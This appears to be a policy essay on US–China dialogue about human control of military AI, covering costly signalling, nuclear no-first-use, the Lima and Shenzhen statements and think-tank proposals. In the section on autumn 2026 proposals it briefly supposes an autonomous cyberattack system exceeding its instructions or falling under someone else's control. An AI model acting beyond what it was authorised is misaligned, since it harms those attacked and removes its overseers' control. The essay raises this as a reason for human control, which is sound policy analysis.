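Since outsiders can check so little, a state that wants its rival to believe it has to arrange to suffer if it lies. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how states and companies might do this. Besides the two kinds of costly signal that Fearon distinguished, sunk costs and tied hands, it discusses installment costs and reducible costs. A state incurs installment costs over time, for example by agreeing to host inspections every year. It incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover some of them later, depending on how it behaves. Control stations for a whole drone fleet are an example, because a state gets value for the money it spent only if operators use them.

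Publishing the policy is the easiest step, and it lets soldiers, suppliers and legislators who may know that the claim is false read it. Governments seem to think that published statements have consequences for them. In February 2026 the United States and China both refused to sign a non-binding declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain, according to ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*. Dislike of the forum may partly explain this, but a state that thought the declaration meant nothing would have had little reason to refuse.

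Putting the policy into law commits a state more firmly, as the American rules on nuclear weapons show. In June 2026, President Trump's signature alone was enough to rescind the guidance against removing people from nuclear decisions. But AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop for those decisions. A president cannot repeal an act of Congress alone. A rival should still read the wording closely, because "calls for" is weaker than "forbids". Governments can also change or ignore laws.

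A state could also name the official responsible for the policy. A general who has to sign a yearly statement that no drone of a certain type attacks vehicles without approval will probably demand evidence from subordinates first. This would improve the state's knowledge of its own forces, which is sometimes poor, as the recent audit of Pentagon AI projects showed. A government that planned to deceive its rival would be willing to let one general take the blame, so the signature protects better against careless falsehoods than against deliberate ones.

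The state could then promise to notify its rival of changes, since a briefing that is true in March may be out of date by October. The rival could treat silence as a claim that nothing has changed, and a state that secretly loosened its rules would break its promise each time. A liar could take any of these steps at little risk unless somebody was likely to find out, so they work best alongside the outward signs. The steps also conflict with secrecy, and CSET warns that signals sometimes confuse part of their audience.

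### Rules that change in war

A state may describe its rules truthfully in peacetime and abandon them in war. Maritime law once required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking the ship. Lamberth and Scharre recount that Germany tried to comply at first in the First World War, but surfaced submarines were vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. Requiring human approval puts a state at a similar disadvantage when the enemy jams the link that carries the approval.

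A rule can also collapse by accident. At the start of the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided attacking each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which Lamberth and Scharre cite, found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A drone strike on a hospital misidentified as a barracks could start a similar escalation.

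The best-documented recent case of looser approval rules comes from Israel. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the military's leaders authorised mid-ranking officers to order strikes that each risked killing up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. In April 2024, the magazine +972 quoted Israeli intelligence officers as saying they spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender suggested, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine every target independently.

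If those officers' account is right, Israel could truthfully have told any foreign government that a person approved every target. At 20 seconds per attack, the 50 operators in the earlier example could have approved all 600 attacks in four minutes. A briefing is therefore much more useful if it covers what the operator has to check before approving, not just the fact that an operator approves.

In Ukraine, the pressure toward autonomy has come largely from jamming. Both sides have fielded drones that can keep following a target the pilot has marked and finish the attack if the link fails. In October 2023, New Scientist reported a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement that its drones had attacked targets without human help. Shoker and colleagues observe that reported uses of autonomous weapons in the war do not seem to have provoked more retaliation than remotely piloted drones have. This is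 reassuring about escalation, but it also removes one reason not to use autonomous weapons.

A duty to announce such changes would achieve little between states at war, as Russia's refusal to send its military data to the OSCE suggests. It might last longer between rivals who are not fighting each other. Shoker and colleagues note that Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States after invading Ukraine. But American satellites can detect a launch anyway, and Russia has an obvious interest in preventing the United States from mistaking a test for an attack. Russia would gain less from reporting a change of rules that nobody could see.

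The duty would be hardest to keep in a crisis. Lamberth and Scharre worry that a device monitoring a weapon's software could cause alarm by reporting an innocent update on the eve of a conflict. A notice that drones no longer waited for approval would be even more alarming, and might tempt the rival to strike first. A state that foresaw this would delay either the notice or the change itself, and the duty would have done some good if it delayed the change.

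A state would probably find it easier to explain in peacetime which rules it would relax in war, and on whose order. It could then report any other change within 30 days, the Pentagon's deadline for telling Congress about a waiver. The rival would prepare for the looser rules, as a prudent general staff would anyway, and the briefing would not become false just because war broke out.

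## What the United States and China have told each other

China has described its wartime rules for nuclear weapons since 16 October 1964, when it tested its first bomb and promised never to be the first to use one. The United States has never made that promise, and its officials have mostly wanted China to disclose other things, such as how many warheads it has and how many more it plans to build. The two governments have since begun to talk about AI, and the same disagreement over what is worth disclosing affects those talks.

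### Intentions before capabilities

Chinese officials have often argued that a state's intentions matter more than its capabilities. This argument suited China when its arsenal was small. For decades it had at most a few dozen missiles that could reach the American mainland, and publishing their number and locations would have shown the United States what to strike to disarm it. The United States could safely announce in 2010 that it had 5,113 warheads, because some were at sea on submarines that China could not find. In the Chinese view, openness about numbers favours the stronger side, and a promise not to use nuclear weapons first addresses a rival's main concern.

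American officials reply that nobody can check a promise about a future war, and that a leader could quickly abandon it. China's nuclear posture gives the promise some support, because China has traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which makes sense for a state that plans to strike only after being struck. But the Pentagon's estimate of the Chinese stockpile rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024, and China has built hundreds of new missile silos. A state might do this because it fears losing its ability to retaliate or because it wants the option of striking first. China has said little about why it is expanding its arsenal, although it says it prefers to discuss intentions.

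Chinese officers have not always described the policy the same way. In July 2005 Major General Zhu Chenghu told foreign journalists that China might respond with nuclear weapons if American forces struck its territory with conventional ones. Beijing called this a personal opinion. That October General Jing Zhiyuan, who commanded China's missile forces, received the US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, at their headquarters and restated the no-first-use policy. Jing spoke with more authority than Zhu, but he had good reason to reassure a visitor. Zhu may have wanted to deter the United States from defending Taiwan, so an American listener could not safely assume that either general was being candid.

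In June 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin also agreed not to target their nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify this, and either could have entered new targets within minutes. A promise about drone software would have similar problems.

### Briefings among the nuclear powers

The United States sets out its nuclear policy in nuclear posture reviews, and American officials have briefed Chinese officials on them, including the 2010 review. The Chinese could already read the published text, so they could learn something new only from the answers to their questions. They particularly wanted to know whether Washington accepted that China would always be able to retaliate, or hoped to prevent this with missile defence. The 2010 review spoke of "strategic stability" with China but did not settle the matter. Later administrations have not settled it either,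 and officials cannot clear it up in a briefing if their government wants to keep it ambiguous.

The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have met as a group since 2009. China led their work on a glossary of nuclear terms, published in 2015. The United States chaired a discussion of doctrine among their experts in Cairo in June 2023, and China chaired another in Dubai in December 2024. The talks continued despite the war in Ukraine, perhaps because the five share an interest in defending their special status under the treaty. They publish very little about the talks, so outsiders cannot tell whether any state went beyond its published doctrine.

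The best-known joint statement by the five nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, shows how limited such commitments can be. On 3 January 2022 their leaders affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Eight weeks later, three days into the invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. This did not strictly contradict the statement, which ruled out fighting a nuclear war but not threatening one.

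### The talks that stopped over Taiwan

On 6 November 2023, American and Chinese officials met in Washington for their first official talks on nuclear arms control in nearly five years. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, led the American delegation, and Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese one. The Americans asked for more openness about China's arsenal and for practical steps to reduce risk, such as advance notice of missile launches. They complained afterwards that they had received no substantive response. Neither government has published anything it learned there about the other's forces.

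The Chinese foreign ministry suspended the talks on 17 July 2024, before a second round could take place, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. China continued to promote its own approach, and that same month it formally proposed that the five nuclear powers negotiate a no-first-use treaty, which would be an agreement about intentions.

Chinese participants had been more specific at unofficial talks in Shanghai in March 2024. Reuters reported that they told American scholars and former officials that China would not threaten to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan, because it was convinced it could win there with conventional forces. This reason makes the promise somewhat easier to believe, since a country that expects to win has less need to make nuclear threats. But China would benefit if Americans believed it would win, whether or not it had ruled out nuclear threats.

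In September 2024, two months after suspending the talks, China notified the United States before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. With that warning, American officers did not have to work out within minutes what the launch meant. The Pentagon called the notice a step in the right direction. It was close to what the Americans had asked for in Washington, though China gave it once and on its own terms.

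### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and the two governments held them in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation that included officials responsible for science, industry and the internet. Neither government named a military officer among the participants.

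At the meeting in Geneva, the Americans raised the safety of advanced AI and its misuse, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry and wanted the United Nations to have the main role in governing AI. Two weeks before the meeting, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, had publicly urged China and Russia to declare, as the United States, Britain and France already had, that only people would decide to use nuclear weapons. The meeting produced no such declaration and no date for another session.

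China did make the declaration six months later. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The United States was restating a rule already in its 2022 posture review. China had not made the commitment publicly before, but it gave up little by doing so, since there was no sign that Beijing had ever planned to let a computer launch its missiles.

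Lora Saalman of the Stockholm institute SIPRI called the principle an important point of agreement between the two countries, but noted that both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The statement covers only the decision to launch, and a human would still be making that decision if a president launched because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles. To learn about the earlier steps, a Chinese officer would have to ask how the American early-warning system handles a doubtful signal and who checks it, and an American officer would have to ask the same about China's.

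### The trade officials take over

After Donald Trump returned to office, trade negotiators took over the subject. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations at the Beijing summit in May 2026 discussed a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Such groups threaten both governments, so the protocol was easier to discuss than either country's weapons.

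In September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Americans proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said the aim was to move from opacity towards transparency between the world's two leading AI powers.

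Trump and Xi approved the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House described the same agreement but called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) notes that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use this term. The Chinese text, however, says "AI" throughout. Since the two accounts differ even on the name, the governments will probably need more than a summit to agree on what "human control" means.

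The Chinese list has a separate item on the military. The two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, and Beijing's account of the planned memorandum does not mention AI.

On 10 November, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the AI dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Such an exchange would resemble a briefing on human-control policy. But Bessent was talking about AI in general, and neither government would learn when the other's military drones may fire by hearing how a company tests a chatbot.

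### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He then said that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Finally, he said that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

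These are different commitments. Bessent's first version might forbid a drone that attacks any transmitting radar without an operator's approval, unless "involved" covers the person who launched it. His second version would allow the drone, because destroying one radar is hardly a major military action. Under his third version, a general could order an offensive and let machines choose every target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires human judgment over the use of force, so an agreement in the third form would probably not require the United States to change anything.

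The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi wanted the two countries to work together against the safety risks of AI and to make sure that it always stays under human control. It does not mention military decisions or say that Trump agreed. No written statement from either government contained the agreement Bessent described. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

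| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (written) | The same (written) |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence" and an incident channel (written) | A dialogue on AI and an incident channel; AI must stay under human control (written) |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions, or in major ones (Bessent, in an interview) | AI must always stay under human control (written, as Xi's view) |

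Xi may have agreed to something specific in private that Beijing preferred not to publish, but it is at least as likely that he repeated China's usual phrase about human control and Bessent took it to cover weapons. China has used that phrase about military AI since 2021, so in that case Bessent would have been right about China's position but wrong that the two presidents had made a new agreement.

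Without a text, anyone who later questions either side about the agreement has nothing to quote. After Lima, an American could hold a Chinese official to a sentence that Beijing had published itself. After Shenzhen, an American who accused China of breaking the agreement would have to cite a television interview with the American treasury secretary. A Chinese official who accused the United States would also have difficulty, because Bessent gave three versions of the agreement and Washington could point to whichever one it had kept.

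### Who has been in the room

No published account of the AI talks mentions a serving military officer attending any session. Diplomats and technology officials met in Geneva, and trade officials ran the talks in 2026. There is also no public evidence that either government has briefed the other on its rules for autonomous weapons or on how it approves them. By contrast, the 1988 talks were between Carlucci and Yazov, who ran their countries' armed forces, and doctrine was on their agenda from the start.

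By early December, neither government had announced that the session promised for November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as still pending and noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The leaders' talk in Shenzhen may have replaced the session, or officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

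The advantage of using trade officials is that Bessent and He report to people who can change policy. But neither could explain what a drone does when it loses its radio link, and they also have to discuss tariffs, chips and rare earths in the same meetings.

It is also unclear who would replace them. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry formally covers AI as well as nuclear weapons, while in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for AI. The department is China's obvious choice to send, but it is the wrong one for this purpose because its diplomats do not command the People's Liberation Army, which answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, and may know little about the army's rules for using AI.

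### The proposals of autumn 2026

The most developed proposals come from unofficial talks. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Participants have included retired officers such as John Allen, a Marine general who headed Brookings at the time. In September 2026 Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, a pair of proposals by two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University.

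Sisson wants to let only people start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim would have little time to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and health care. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Jiang also suggested a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both countries would use the term for the same degree of autonomy.

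Jiang's definition comes closest to a doctrine exchange. To write one, the two governments would first have to tell each other what their operators do, whether a person approves each target, and for which weapons. They might fail to agree, as the OSCE states did when they gave up on common definitions of cyber terms. Even so, each side would know more about the other's rules than it can learn from the phrase "human control".

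In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) looks to the Cold War for guidance on the official dialogue, while cautioning that both the politics and the technology are different now. Lonergan judges the dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI, change the balance of power between them, or include any means of enforcement or verification. A doctrine briefing would also be a confidence-building measure, but the official plan to discuss "risks and benefits" does not commit either country to give one.

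In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take as their model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from the precedents that a dialogue can last if it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and offers both sides something they value. If the AI dialogue followed its model closely, military officers would take part.

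Tsinghua CISS proposes starting with misuse by non-state groups, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than with the armed forces, which it sees as the clearest opportunity for early co-operation. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) emphasises building a habit of talking before one is needed.

| Proposal | Main idea | How close it comes to a doctrine briefing |
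|---|---|---|
| Sisson | Only people may start certain AI-enabled cyberattacks | Sets a rule; neither side has to explain its existing ones |
| Jiang | Nuclear red lines, a shared definition of human control, a military hotline | The definition would require each side to explain its rules |
| Lonergan | Treat the official dialogue as confidence-building | A briefing would fit, but the official plan does not promise one |
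| Godek and Elmgren | A standing dialogue on AI risks and incidents | Provides a regular meeting that could include one |
| Tsinghua CISS | Begin with misuse by non-state groups | Begins with subjects other than military doctrine |

An earlier Brookings publication, *Steps toward AI governance*, separates measures that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely from measures that limit the harm once one begins. A briefing is mainly the first kind, but it could also make a hotline, which is the second kind, more useful. Suppose an American drone attacks a Chinese radar and Washington calls to say that the drone malfunctioned. If a Chinese officer had learned at a briefing that such drones need an operator's approval to attack in peacetime, the officer could ask whether anyone had approved this attack and use the answer to judge the explanation.

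Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings and Tsinghua proposals. The two have agreed to the civilian equivalent of the hotline, but not to any briefing. This is understandable, because an incident channel does not require either side to reveal anything until something goes wrong.

### Cutting off the talks

China has repeatedly called off military and nuclear talks to punish the United States over Taiwan. It cancelled the maritime safety meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island. Those meetings resumed only in 2024, the same year China suspended the arms control talks. Russia stayed away from the 2021 doctrine seminar in a similar protest. When one government values the talks more than its rival does, the rival can threaten to stop them, and they are most likely to stop when tension is highest.

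Defenders can point out that the maritime meetings resumed, which is one reason Godek and Elmgren chose them as a model. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level and military contacts in September was meant to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting went ahead. This was a modest test of whether meetings can survive such disputes, because Xi was hosting the whole summit and had a trade truce to protect.

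Suspending talks also does less damage to a briefing than to a hotline. A hotline is useless if nobody answers it, but an officer who learned in March how a rival's drones behave without a radio link still knows it in October. However, while talks are suspended, nobody will tell the officer if a software update changes that behaviour.

AsiaOne cites a related doubt about the existing military hotline from Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon was crossing the United States. Junior Chinese officers have little freedom to act, and Freeman writes that nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the leadership has chosen a response, which can take days. A scheduled briefing therefore suits China better than a crisis call, because the leadership can approve the text in advance. But questions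 would be less useful, because an officer who may only repeat the approved text will evade one about lost radio links even if the army has a careful rule, and the Americans could mistake the evasion for a sign of carelessness. The Americans could send their questions a month ahead and expect written answers, but this would give China time to prepare false ones.

### Saying what everyone already knew

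Critics can also object that the two governments only repeat existing policy to each other. Xi's words in Shenzhen could have come from China's 2021 position paper. As early as March 2023, CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* urged the two countries to go beyond unilateral statements and develop shared measures.

The Lima statement is the best counterexample, because in it China accepted a commitment that the United States had publicly requested. A joint statement can also outlast the policy behind it. The Lima statement did not stop Trump from rescinding the American guidance on the subject, but a Chinese official can still quote what an American president affirmed in Lima and ask whether it holds.

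Repetition would be more useful if it included detail. China says that it values intentions over capabilities, and a briefing on military AI would be almost entirely about intentions and procedures. Neither side would have to count warheads or hand over software. China would therefore be providing the kind of openness it has long recommended. If Chinese officers were willing to explain who approves an autonomous weapon and when an operator must intervene, China's long-standing preference for discussing intentions would look sincere. If they offered only the phrase "human control", Americans would have more reason to think that the preference was a way of avoiding disclosure. Americans would have to judge this fairly, since their own government has not said which of Bessent's three versions it agreed to.

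Some former American officials defend the talks for a different reason, which is that they give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it is awkward to make in public because Chinese officials can read it too.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, replying to earlier work by Sisson, argues that any confidence-building between the two countries has to get past the security dilemma that underlies these disputes. Taken strictly, this is circular, because rivals would need some confidence before they could begin to build it. The Soviet and American defence chiefs got around the problem in 1988 by starting to talk while each still suspected the other's doctrine. Washington and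 Beijing could do the same with a subject on which candour carries little risk, such as how their unarmed drones behave when they meet at sea.
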